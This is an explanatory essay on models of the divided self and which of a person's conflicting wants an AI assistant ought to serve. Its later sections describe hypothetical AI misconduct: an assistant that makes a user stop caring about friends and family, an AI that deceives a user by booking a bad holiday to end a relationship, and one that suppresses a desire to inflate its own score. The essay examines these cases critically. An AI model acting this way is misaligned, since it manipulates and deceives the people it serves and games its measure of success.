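# Humans modeled as multiple subagents and which part an AI should serve

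## What does it mean to say that a person has conflicting parts?

People often want things they cannot have together. Philosophers since Plato have compared a person in that position to a community whose members disagree, and economists and psychologists have built models on the same idea. The idea matters in practice for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. An assistant told to do what someone wants has to work out what she wants, and if she is divided, there may be more than one answer.

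Suppose a woman named Mara is writing a book and has a free evening. She can work on the book, have dinner with friends, or go to bed early. At noon she asks her AI assistant to keep her working on the book that evening. At nine she tells it to stop.

One way to describe Mara is to divide her into parts, meaning components of a person that one can describe as having preferences of their own. (Some writers say "subagents", and economists tend to say "selves".) Suppose she has three, which order the evening like this:

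| Part | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | book | bed | dinner |
| Companionship | dinner | book | bed |
| Rest | bed | dinner | book |

Mara's ambition ranks going to bed second, because she writes well in the morning when she is rested. Her desire for companionship ranks working on the book second, because her friends are waiting to read it. Her desire for rest ranks dinner second, because dinner at least gets her away from the desk.

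### Preferences, rankings and numbers

A preference is somebody's comparison of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "agent A prefers X to Y", which separates it from a claim that X is simply better. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the word can mean a disposition to choose an option, a liking for it, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. These can differ within one person. At nine o'clock, Mara is about to close the laptop and would enjoy dinner more, but she still thinks she ought to write.

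A ranking puts all the options in order. It has to be complete, which means that of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. It also has to be transitive, which means that if the book is at least as good as bed and bed is at least as good as dinner, then the book is at least as good as dinner. Each row of the table is a ranking, but it is less clear whether Mara as a whole has one.

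A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a more preferred outcome gets a higher number. If the numbers only have to show the order, any numbers in the right order will do, but the choice of numbers can change the result when they are added across parts. If each part's first choice gets 2 points, its second 1 and its last 0, the three evenings tie at 3 points each. If ambition scores the book at 10 instead of 2, ambition's ranking stays the same, but the book wins with 11. Decision theorists give the gaps between numbers a meaning by looking at choices between gambles. For example, they ask how large a chance of the book, with dinner as the alternative, would be worth as much to ambition as a certain early night. This sets a scale within one part, but it doesn't establish how a point of ambition compares with a point of rest.

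An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the parts' preferences into one choice or one ranking. Examples include adding up scores and majority voting. Voting doesn't help Mara much, because two of her three parts prefer the book to bed, two prefer bed to dinner, and two prefer dinner to the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other ways of handling conflict, including treating every disagreement as a tie, weighing the considerations by intuition, and changing one of the preferences to fit the rest.

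A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how to weigh them. The standard example in philosophy is an addict who would prefer not to want to smoke. Mara's request at noon probably expresses a meta-preference too, because she expects to want company by nine and would rather not base her evening on that wish.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts instead with what a person does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function scores each situation and action, and the learner looks for scores that would make the behaviour sensible. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses a broader definition that drops the word "optimal" and asks for an agent's reward function given its policy or observed behaviour.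 An assistant would be doing this if it watched Mara's evenings for a month and worked out from them how much she values her book.

### Why the unity of the person matters to an AI

Most methods for learning what a person wants assume that one set of preferences lies behind her words and actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which trains a model on people's comparisons between its answers), and direct preference optimization (a later method that does a similar job without a separate reward model). All three represent her preferences as a single reward or utility function.

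These methods do allow for mistakes. The most common model of error, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility of *c*). When *β* is zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows she picks the best option more reliably. Suppose that over thirty evenings Mara writes on twelve, sees friends on twelve and goes to bed early on six. The model fits this perfectly. It gives writing and seeing friends equal utility, puts going to bed early lower by (ln 2)/*β*, and treats the variation from evening to evening as noise. Mara may have been badly torn on most of those evenings, but the model can't represent that, and it would assign the same utilities to a woman who didn't care whether she wrote or went out.

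In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model one person as holding several "priorities", each a complete and transitive ordering of the options. They show that a standard family of choice models is the special case in which all the evidence is reduced to a single difference in score. In those models, indecision is only random variation between decisive answers.

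*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that when people hold several layers of preference at once, a single objective also tends to favour whatever is easiest to measure. Recommender systems are a familiar example. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who opens a music service at work to hear calm music. Her deliberate side decides whether to engage with the music the service plays, and her impulsive side determines for how long. If a favourite artist keeps her listening three times as long as calm music does, a service that maximizes listening time will keep playing the artist until she rejects that music more than two-thirds of the time. She can teach the service to play calm music, but she has to make the effort, not the service.

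In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar ask whether a person is aligned with herself in the same sense that an AI is meant to be aligned with her. For example, does Mara act as Mara wants, in the sense of "wants" that the designers had in mind for the assistant? They argue that for most alignment proposals the answer is no or unclear, and that the proposals don't make this problem explicit.

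The assistant still has to do something at nine o'clock. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, a later instruction supersedes a conflicting earlier one from the same level of authority, so by default the assistant stops. That suits an ordinary change of mind, but Mara made her noon request because she expected to take it back. Anthropic's guidance asks its Claude models to use judgement in weighing a user's immediate desires, her final goals, her right to decide about her own life and her long-term wellbeing. Mara could cite different items on that list at noon and at nine. Neither company's default settles what an assistant should aim for when the person instructing it is divided.

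### Conflict, agents and moral claims

People who speak of a divided self often fail to distinguish three claims that need separate support. The first is that a person's preferences conflict. The second is that it is useful to describe this conflict as one between agents. The third is that the parts matter morally in their own right, so that overriding one could wrong it.

A person can have conflicting preferences without being made up of several agents. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, preference orderings conflict if one puts X above Y and another puts Y above X. Its main example is choosing a design for a building, where cost, sustainability, beauty and fire safety each rank the designs differently, though none of them is an agent. The same notation also describes a group of people planning a holiday together, which may be why it is so easy to start treating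 considerations as agents. Flanigan and Si's account of conflict doesn't need separate agents either. Someone deciding how to steer a runaway trolley may want both to save the most people and to save her family. These aims conflict strongly when a thousand strangers are on one side and her mother is on the other, but both are ways in which one person evaluates the outcome.

In Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model, a person has parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world and an aggregation mechanism. They say it is sometimes useful to represent the parts as agents and sometimes not. A reasonable test is whether a part does anything that a change in the strength of a wish wouldn't explain. The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks it does. In *First Person Plural* (2008), he describes a dieter and a cake eater inside one head. When the cake is far away, the dieter has a strength of 5 and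 the cake eater 2. As the cake gets closer, the cake eater rises to 6 and takes over. A growing appetite would be enough to explain this, but Bloom adds that each side also plans against the other. The dieter buys small portions in advance, and the cake eater comes up with arguments, such as that you only live once.

This is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. Someone with no parts who foresaw that her tastes would shift by evening would have the same reason to limit her options at noon. Bloom reports an experiment in which the psychiatrist George Ainslie gave pigeons a key that, if they pecked it early, removed a later temptation to take a small, quick reward. Some pigeons learned to use it, so self-binding can occur in animals that few people would describe as having several inner agents. It would be better evidence for such agents if Mara at nine reliably produced reasons that served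 her wish for company and that she rejected the next morning. Bloom also concedes that the idea of many selves fits ordinary experience badly. A person who learns that she will be tortured tomorrow feels terror, but on a strict reading of the idea she ought to feel sympathy for whoever will have her body by then.

Moral claims about parts require still more support. People find it useful to describe a chess program as an agent that wants to win, but nobody wrongs the program by beating it. A part of Mara might likewise be only a useful fiction for predicting what she does. It would be bad for Mara if she never saw her friends, but she could complain about that on her own behalf, whether or not the part of her that wants companionship has a complaint of its own. To establish that the part has its own complaint, one would have to show that it is somebody for whom things can go well or badly,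 and neither the existence of a conflict nor the success of an agent model shows that.

Bloom's remarks on which self should prevail show how easily a metaphor can settle whether a person's parts are like separate people. He writes that the inner community "shouldn't be a democracy, but it shouldn't be a dictatorship, either", and compares some of its members to small children, who don't get a vote. Yet he usually favours the long-term self because it has had more time to reflect, is less selfish and talks to other people. Those are reasons to trust its judgement, and they would hold just as well if the "selves" were moods. The choice of a rule for combining preferences can introduce the same assumption. Majority voting counts the preferences as equals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly use it for the wishes of different persons but not for the different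 aspects of a decision. Giving ambition, companionship and rest one vote each therefore assumes that they resemble three people.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more serious argument for treating parts of a person as having something like separate standing. He saw a person as a series of overlapping selves, connected by memory, physical continuity and similarity of character, and on his view distant stages of one life may be as separate as different people. If he is right, Mara at seventy may have claims against Mara at thirty. But his argument is about how a life is connected over time, and it could apply even to someone whose later selves wanted exactly what she wants now. It gives no reason to grant separate standing to Mara's ambition and her desire for rest when they conflict on a single evening.

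### Noon and nine o'clock

Mara's difficulty has two forms. The first is conflict at one moment. At six o'clock, with a message from her friends on her phone, she may feel all three pulls at once. The second is a reversal over time. She gives one instruction at noon and the opposite one by nine, and she may be quite decided both times.

A person's desires can conflict over time without conflicting at any one moment. Bloom retells an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, who as a boy resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. In the night he woke too cold to fetch the blanket and swore to put it back. At the next bedtime, warm again and dreaming of Antarctica, he left it off.

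Mara's reversal can be explained without dividing her into parts. Economists have usually assumed that people discount the future exponentially, so that a good worth *v* is worth *v*/(1 + *r*)^*t* when it is *t* hours away. Under that formula, the ratio between the values of two goods three hours apart stays the same however far off they both are, so Mara could not switch merely because the evening had come closer. Ainslie and others proposed a hyperbolic curve instead, *v*/(1 + *kt*). Suppose that dinner at nine is worth 5 to her, the pages she would have finished by midnight are worth 10, and *k* is 1. At noon, dinner is worth 5/10, or 0.5, and the pages are worth 10/13, or about 0.77, so she chooses the book. At nine, dinner is worth 5 and the pages, still three hours off, are worth 10/4, or 2.5, so she chooses dinner, even though her tastes and the formula have stayed the same.

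A person can also reverse an instruction without being in conflict. Mara may have learned since noon that the chapter is finished, or that a friend has had bad news. Her nine o'clock instruction is then better informed, and she would have given it at noon had she known. An assistant that holds her to the book without asking risks treating a response to new information as weakness.

Conflict at one moment is harder to see from outside, because there are no two instructions to compare. If the assistant makes Mara pick between the book and dinner, it gets an answer whether she is torn or indifferent. Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict, where strong considerations point in opposite directions, from indifference, where nothing much favors either option, as when the trolley threatens only an old sandwich or a plastic bag. In their simulations, forcing an answer led to large errors on some measures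 of what the learner had inferred and modest errors on others, depending on how people resolved their indecision. Letting people say they were undecided could considerably reduce the number of questions the learner needed. Mara's assistant could similarly accept "I'm torn" as a reply.

Mara's two instructions don't support attributing the one at noon to ambition and the one at nine to companionship. At noon she also knew that she was tired and that her friends were meeting, and she made her request after weighing all of this to some degree. At nine she said only "stop", which could have meant that she wanted to go to dinner or to bed.

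## What models of the mind divide a person into parts, and how good is the evidence?

Plato's argument in the *Republic* for dividing the soul starts with a thirsty man who won't drink. He reasons that one thing can't do opposite things at the same time and in the same respect, so the part that draws the man to the water, appetite, must differ from the part that holds him back, reason. He adds a third part, spirit, to account for anger and pride, citing a man named Leontius who was furious with himself for wanting to stare at some corpses.

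*You are both one self and many selves*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, says that without a theory of the self, it is hard to tell whether such conflicts reveal more than one agent. The self might be a product of mental processes or something that underlies them. Plato's argument at least shows that the man has two sources of motivation, but that doesn't make either of them an agent, just as the competing aims in a building's design aren't agents.

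### How much a part contains

Later models differ most in how complex they make each part. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky made the parts very simple. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), a child playing with blocks has an "agent" called Builder, which does nothing but switch on simpler agents that find, grasp and place blocks. Builder competes with Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Both work under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. The longer Builder and Wrecker stay deadlocked, the weaker Play becomes against its rivals, so a child who can't decide what to do with the blocks goes off to eat.

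In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie divides a person into "interests", each of which has grown up around getting a particular reward. Interests mostly take turns, because hyperbolic discounting makes each one strongest when its reward is near, but they can still bargain. Suppose that every evening Mara can either go out to dinner, which is worth 6 to her immediately, or write, which is worth 10 the next day, and that she divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. If she considers only tonight, dinner is worth 6 and writing 5, so she goes out. If she treats tonight's choice as a precedent for the next three evenings, the four dinners are worth 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5, or 12.5, and the writing is worth 5 + 3.33 + 2.5 + 2, or about 12.8, so she writes.

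In Ainslie's account of willpower, a lapse harms Mara beyond that one evening because it leads her to expect further lapses. He compares her successive interests to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating once but all of them do badly if everyone cheats. As with self-binding, though, one person with foresight could make the same calculation.

According to shard theory, a person's parts form through reinforcement. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner describe a baby who happens to get juice in her mouth. Her brain strengthens the computations that had just run, such as those that moved her hand towards the juice. After many such episodes she has a "shard", a cluster of computations that becomes active in similar situations and pushes towards juice. As she learns more about the world, the shard also starts to favour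 plans, such as going to the kitchen. Shards share one picture of the world, and Pope and Turner don't regard them as little agents. On this account, Mara's wish for company is activated by her friends' message, rather than being constantly present and suppressed all afternoon.

There is some evidence from artificial networks that a system can contain a separable pull towards something without containing a separate agent that wants it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. The network pursued different goals in different contexts, and eleven of its channels tracked the location of the cheese. By editing those channels, the researchers could partly control where the network went.

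Kulveit (2018), in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, wanted parts more complex than Minsky's, which often seemed too close to logic gates, but simpler than psychologists' subpersonalities, which were "almost fully human". Kulveit starts from predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory input and act partly to make their predictions come true. In this model, a subsystem tracks some variable, such as hunger or social status, and "predicts" its desirable state. The gap between that prediction and the current state is a prediction error, which creates a need for action. Tracking social status takes far more computation than tracking hunger.

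In this model, goals and beliefs use the same mechanism, so a person who strongly predicts failure may act in ways that bring it about. Kulveit suspects that utility functions describe the subsystems better than the whole person, whose decisions result from the subsystems interacting. Kulveit calls all this a best guess and acknowledges having no formal training in neuroscience. A commenter pointed out that, under predictive processing, anything that runs on prediction error acts like an agent. If so, the theory gives no special reason to describe the parts as agent-like but not the whole person.

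The parts in Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy, are much more like people. "Exiles" hold painful memories, "managers" keep the exiles out of consciousness, and "firefighters" suppress or distract from the pain when an exile surfaces anyway. Richard Schwartz, the school's founder, says in *These parts will fight to the end to protect you* (Kseib, 2021) that people have such parts from birth. Kaj Sotala at first dismissed the idea as nonsense, but then worked out in *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019) how a robot might acquire something similar by learning.

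Sotala's robot stores its near-disasters and uses them to train a fear model, which raises an alarm in similar situations. The robot may already be in danger by then, so it also has managers, which learn to predict and block whatever would set off the alarm, and firefighters, which try to get the robot out of danger once the alarm has started. These parts communicate through a global workspace, an idea from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes one item at a time available to many specialized systems. At each step the parts vote on what the workspace should hold, and the robot picks an item at random, with chances proportional to the votes. The robot acts on an intention only if that intention stays in the workspace for several steps.

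If the intention to write gets half the votes at each step and has to stay in the workspace for three steps, it succeeds one time in eight. If a manager that links writing to past humiliation votes for enough distractions to cut the intention's share of the votes to a tenth, it succeeds one time in a thousand. Another system composes a story about the robot's actions but has no access to the votes, so it may conclude that the robot is just forgetful. Parts can also form alliances without having access to each other. A manager that fears the hot stove can learn to support cooking dinner, because that keeps a curious part's plan to touch the stove out of the workspace.

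Sotala presents this as a reason to think something like Internal Family Systems could be true, but says that peer-reviewed evidence for the therapy was conspicuously scarce. The robot example shows that ordinary learning could produce such parts, but not whether it did so in people.

The most fully described parts come from economics. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin describe a planner who cares about a whole lifetime and a series of doers who each care only about the present. Today's doer would spend all the money within reach. The planner can make spending less pleasant, for example through guilt, or put the money out of reach.

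Drew Fudenberg and David Levine gave self-control an explicit price in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006). In a simple version of their model, a long-run self chooses the actions *a*_*t* that maximize

Σ *δ*^*t* [*u*(*a*_*t*) − *γ*(max *u* − *u*(*a*_*t*))]

Here *u* is enjoyment at the time, *δ* discounts the future, max *u* is the enjoyment from the most tempting option available, and *γ* is the effort of resisting that option per point of enjoyment given up. Suppose Mara would get 5 points from dinner tonight and 1 from writing, and *γ* is 0.5. If she writes, she gives up 4 points of enjoyment and loses another 2 to the effort of resisting dinner. To make up for this, the book has to bring her more than 6 points later, after discounting. If dinner weren't available, she wouldn't have to resist it, so she has a reason to turn off her phone at noon.

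Fudenberg and Levine's model starts as a game between two selves who enjoy the same things and differ only in whether they look ahead. It ends as one decision-maker who loses utility by resisting temptation, so behaviour that fits the model can't establish that there are two selves. An experiment in Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin's *Heart and Mind in Conflict* (1999) can't establish this either. About three-fifths of people holding a seven-digit number in memory chose chocolate cake over fruit salad, compared with about two-fifths of those remembering two digits. Resisting cake seems to use some limited capacity, but a single self with limited attention could behave the same way.

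### The dispute over brain scans

If people have a patient self and an impatient one, brain scans might be able to distinguish them. McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, scanned 14 people as they chose between a smaller gift certificate sooner and a larger one later. The certificates were worth $5 to $40 and arrived between the same day and six weeks later. When one option was available that day, activity rose in areas closely connected with the brain's dopamine system, including the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex responded to the choices whatever the delay, and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. McClure and colleagues concluded that the brain has one system that favours immediate rewards and another that is more patient.

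People usually value an immediate reward more than a delayed one, so in this experiment an area that tracked the value of every reward would look like an area for immediate rewards. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, separated the two possibilities. They offered ten people a choice between $20 immediately and a larger sum later, varying the later sum up to about $110 and its delay from six hours to 180 days. Since the immediate option never changed, it couldn't explain differences in brain activity from one choice to the next.

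Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value each person placed on the delayed reward, as inferred from that person's choices. In more patient people, activity therefore fell more slowly as the delay grew. This is evidence against the idea that these areas belong to an impatient system, whose activity should fall faster with delay than the value the person places on the reward.

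Both studies were small, but Kable and Glimcher's design tests the disputed claim more directly. Their results make an impatient self in those areas unlikely, though they don't show that valuation is a single process. In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (2009), Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters as they chose foods. A value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected both health and taste in the dieters who controlled themselves, but only taste in the others. The lateral prefrontal cortex was more active during successful self-control and seemed to adjust the value signal. This looks more like one evaluation with changeable inputs than a contest between two selves.

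### Simulated agents with several selves

Other evidence concerns what a divided mind would be good for. An animal has to keep its temperature, energy and other internal states within narrow ranges. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a way to model this with a single learner, which gets a reward based on its internal state and maximizes the discounted sum of its future rewards. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (Dulberg et al., 2023) compared single learners of this general kind with modular agents, in which each need had its own learner and the learners competed to control the agent's actions.

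The modular agents were much better at keeping their internal variables in range, whether or not the simulated world was changing. They explored without a separate rule telling them to, because an unmet need could push them to try something new. They also kept their advantage as the number of needs grew. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (2018) justifies using modules partly on the grounds that a learner's computational burden grows exponentially with the number of variables it considers. If six variables have ten levels each, a single learner faces a million combinations, while six learners that each watch one variable face sixty situations in total.

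Dulberg and colleagues suggest that "multiple selves" may be an evolved solution to the problem of balancing needs. This is a good reason to look for modules in animals, but a simulation can't show that evolution produced this solution. Several evaluators can also share the same goal. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) discusses artificial agents that learn a series of tasks and keep several value functions, selectively activating or weighting them so that new learning doesn't erase old skills. In one such method, each value function learns from a different sample of the agent's experience, so the agent has several estimates of how to reach the same goal.

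Whether a module resembles an agent can depend on how it learns. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars (2003) studied modules that each score every possible action. An arbiter adds up the scores and picks the action with the highest total. If each module uses ordinary Q-learning, it scores actions as though it alone would control everything that follows, and the arbiter may choose badly. If each module instead learns from what the whole agent goes on to do, the system can learn the best behaviour for the combined reward. Modules of the first kind disagree partly because each one's scores assume it will control later actions, which is a little like having a point of view, whereas modules of the second kind only calculate their parts of a shared total.

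### Little people and other components

Saying that a person resists cake because a little person inside her resists it explains nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that inner people are acceptable if they are stupider than the person they explain, and if one can keep dividing them until a machine could do what remains. Minsky's agents pass that test, although a commenter on Sotala's post recalls that attempts to program the society of mind never worked out. Shards nearly pass, as do Kulveit's subsystems. Thaler and Shefrin's planner fails because it has foresight, lifetime preferences and a strategy, which are most of what a theory of self-control was supposed to explain.

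Managers are plausible as parts of Sotala's robot, where each is a predictor with some votes. The characters that people meet in therapy, with names and faces, are harder to accept. Sotala replies that the personalities aren't essential. Sotala's own parts feel "more like bodily sensations and shards of desire", and when other people meet characters, their brains may be using the machinery for understanding other humans. A person who acts consistently can tell a story about one self, while someone in constant inner conflict may find a story about several selves more convincing. One addict gave the name Stan to the voice that recommended another glass of wine. But Sotala's reply weakens the case for agents. If conflict alone can lead people to imagine characters, how vivid Stan seems is poor evidence that anything like Stan exists.

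Another objection is that the mind has components but they are not agents. A manager might be only a set of habits reinforced because they prevent pain, and a firefighter a set reinforced because they relieve pain once it has started. Or a person might have one general capacity for self-criticism, which they learn to direct at different targets, rather than a separate inner critic for each old injury. A person might persuade a separate critic to take up another role, but could only learn when to use a general capacity.

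Sotala's *Sequence introduction* calls the single agent a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that sometimes fails because of the details it hides. Mara's reversals make her hard to describe as one agent with stable goals, but replacing one agent with five is only one way to add detail. Dennett, with the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, preferred competing "coalitions of contents", none of which has to be a person. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* explains that control may pass back and forth between coalitions that are about equally strong.

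### Parts as features of a self-model

The neuroscience writer and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers the most detailed account of inner conflict without inner agents. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (revised 2026), he describes a person who wants to get up but can't leave a soft pillow. In his account, thoughts have valence, which makes them motivating or demotivating. The feeling of the pillow is motivating, and so is the thought of getting up. Whichever is in mind sets off planning in its favour, so one brain can plan towards two incompatible goals by switching between them. She may look for reasons to stay five more minutes, then a moment later promise herself a coffee at the station if she gets up.

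Byrnes can therefore explain the plotting that made Bloom's dieter and cake eater seem like agents, without assuming a planner on either side. The account also predicts that the two sides won't plan equally well, because elaborate plans usually require a person to think about herself. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit considers driving to a friend's house, where the smell of smoke will weaken her resolve. The plan makes her picture herself smoking, which she dislikes, so it loses its appeal. She may still reach for a cigarette on impulse, but her urge shouldn't lead to a long series of plans to get her to smoke. If disowned urges regularly did lead to such plans, that would count against Byrnes's account.

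*The Active Self* (2024) explains why an urge nevertheless feels external. The brain learns a model of itself, and Byrnes argues that in most people this model includes an "Active Self" that seems to be the source of wanting and deciding. (Byrnes called it the "homunculus" until January 2026.) People attribute a desire to this self when they also like the thought of themselves pursuing it. They experience other motives as urges that act on the self, although both come from the same brain. Some people add other characters to the model, such as "my OCD" telling them to buy something. On this view, the boundary between Mara and her urges is part of her model of herself, not a division in her brain.

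Byrnes's argument rests largely on everyday experience and general neuroscience. To explain why willpower often fails, Byrnes proposes that people have an innate drive against holding their attention in place, but doesn't think anyone has tested this experimentally. The account still allows for a good deal of division within a person, because innate drives and learned heuristics both assign values to thoughts, and those values can conflict. Byrnes also argues that self-models change which thoughts lead to which others, and so change what a person is motivated to do. If Mara thinks of her wish for company as an intruder, she may act on it less often than if she thinks of it as hers.

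### Valuation processes or agents?

Some of the firmest evidence for separate control processes comes from rats. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will press less after eating its fill of that food, which suggests that it was pressing to get the food. After long training, it may keep pressing even when full. In *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau found that rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex kept pressing when full even after brief training, while rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex still pressed less when full after long training.

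Goals and habits are two ways of controlling behaviour, and they can conflict. But a habit of seeking food persists because it doesn't depend on what the food is now worth, so it is odd to describe the habit as a part that wants the food. The division is also harder to demonstrate in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (Sanne de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extended training.

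On present evidence, people have several processes that evaluate options or drive behaviour, and these sometimes disagree. There is little evidence that the processes are agents. An agent would need its own picture of the situation, and it would change its tactics when the rest of the person changed hers. We could test for agency by looking for Sotala's alliances, such as a fear that reliably supports whichever unrelated activity happens to block the thing the person fears, and switches its support when that activity stops working. Finding one would make it reasonable to describe the fear as having a strategy, but it wouldn't be decisive, because a single learner might behave the same way. An assistant can say that Mara's ambition "wants" her to write, as long as it doesn't assume that her brain contains something called ambition that it could consult.

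## What could "do what this person wants" mean if she is divided?

In Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model, an aggregation mechanism, Σ, turns what a person's parts want into actions, using the parts' shared picture of the world. For Mara, Σ is whatever happens in her mind between reading her friends' message and closing the laptop.

In this model, "what Mara wants" could mean the output of Σ, which at nine o'clock is "stop". It could mean what each part wants, which is the book for one, dinner for another and bed for the third. Or it could mean the output of a Pareto-optimal procedure, one that never picks an option if another would suit some part better and no part worse. That condition doesn't help Mara choose among the three evenings, because each is some part's first choice and switching to another would make that part worse off.

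Alignment is a relation between two systems, so what it requires of an AI depends on the person it is aligned with. Unlike "is as tall as", this relation doesn't have to hold between a person and herself, which is why Kulveit and Hadshar could ask whether a person is aligned with herself. We can test this by putting Mara in the place of an AI assistant and checking whether she meets a definition of an aligned one. If an aligned assistant does what Mara would approve of after calm thought, then Mara, who will regret the dinner tomorrow, isn't aligned with herself.

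Mara does pass if "what she wants" means the output of Σ, because her actions are the output of Σ. But this doesn't make the output a good target for an AI, which could do things with her decisions that she couldn't.

### Her decisions, her parts or a copy of her

An AI could take Mara's decisions and requests as its target and ignore how she reaches them. It would then neglect the same parts of her that her way of deciding neglects. Kulveit and Hadshar also think a capable AI could learn how she makes decisions and change that process. In their example, someone asks an assistant to make them more productive at work. The assistant works out that friends, family, sport and art compete with work for attention, and makes the person stop caring about them. It may understand that this isn't what the person really wants, but it does what it was asked.

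Suppose Mara's ambition has a strength of 5, her desire for companionship 3 and her desire for rest 2, and the designers score her assistant by the share of the total strength that favours how she spends her evenings. Only her ambition favours an evening of writing, so that evening scores 5 out of 10, or 50%. If the assistant discourages her from answering her friends until her desire for companionship has no strength left, the same evening scores 5 out of 7, or about 71%, although it is no better than before.

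The productivity example depends on the assistant ignoring everything Mara does except make one request. She also accepts her friends' invitations, and those decisions are outputs of Σ too. An assistant that took them into account would have a reason to leave her friendships alone. But this protects her less as the assistant gets better at changing her, because if she stops caring about her friends, she will also stop accepting their invitations.

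Alternatively, the AI could learn what each part wants and combine their wishes itself, using a better procedure than hers. It might replace something like a majority vote with bargaining, or simulate a much longer deliberation. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone asking for help choosing a holiday with a partner. After simulating years of inner dialogue, the AI concludes that this person actually wants to leave the relationship and stays only out of fear of living alone, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight.

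This AI has overruled the way the person actually makes decisions. It has also deceived them, which is much of why the example is disturbing. An AI that explained its conclusion and let the person choose the hotel would be far less objectionable. But the example still counts against any proposal that lets an AI act on its own calculation of what the parts would agree to, because the AI could treat a refusal as just one more piece of evidence.

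An AI could also learn a copy of the whole person, including the parts, the picture of the world and Σ. Kulveit and Hadshar think this is roughly what happens when developers ignore the problem, and that large language models do something similar. But a copy of Mara at nine o'clock would be as torn as she is, so it isn't clear what the AI should do with it. Kulveit and Hadshar assume the usual next step is to give every component of the copy more computing power. The copy's wants may then depend more on how its components change than on what Mara originally wanted.

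### What more computing power does to the parts

In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit gave two reasons to doubt that a more powerful copy of a person would want what the original wanted. The parts may grow at different rates, and the balance between them may shift even if they grow at the same rate.

Parts might grow at different rates because they need different amounts of computation, as hunger and the desire for social status do. With extra computing power, Mara's desire for rest might grow only a little, while her desire for company might grow a lot because it depends on modelling her friends' minds.

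Kulveit and Hadshar also describe an advantage for parts with simple values. Such a part can use more of its resources to predict the world, and under the conditions of a theorem by Andrew Critch, the best predictor gains priority over time. Suppose each part has 10 units of computing power. Rest uses 1 to work out what it values, leaving 9 for prediction, while companionship uses 6, leaving 4. If each part has 100 units and still needs the same amount to work out its values, they have 99 and 94 left, so rest's relative advantage almost disappears. If the amounts needed grow in proportion, the advantage remains. This argument doesn't fit the toy model, however, because its parts share one picture of the world and so can't differ in how well they predict it.

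Even if a person's parts improve equally, the balance between them may change. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit suggested studying this with board games, by strengthening both players equally and checking whether the value of a position changes. In chess it sometimes would. If White has a forced win that takes twenty moves, two beginners may have roughly even chances, but between two experts White will usually win. Similarly, Mara may keep to a rule of writing on weekdays and seeing friends at weekends partly because she is bad at thinking of excuses to break it.

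Nobody has measured how a person's parts would scale, so these are only possibilities. They don't depend on the parts being agents, though. Either way, a model that learned about Mara from her messages would probably represent her stated ambitions better than her tiredness.

### How questions can favour a part

*Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* also distinguishes four things that alignment with a divided person could mean:

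| What the AI aims at | What Mara's assistant would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Her approval, without asking her | Predict what she will approve of and do it | Only the outcome of her inner conflict counts, and the AI may manipulate her into approving |
| Her approval, with questions | Ask about the evening and learn from her answers | The choice of questions can favour one part |
| The whole system, including how she decides | Use a model trained on a great deal of human data | Parts may scale unequally, and a detailed enough model of a mind might itself suffer |
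| Trying to do what she wants it to do | Work out for itself what "wants" should mean | It may settle on one part when another would have been just as consistent |

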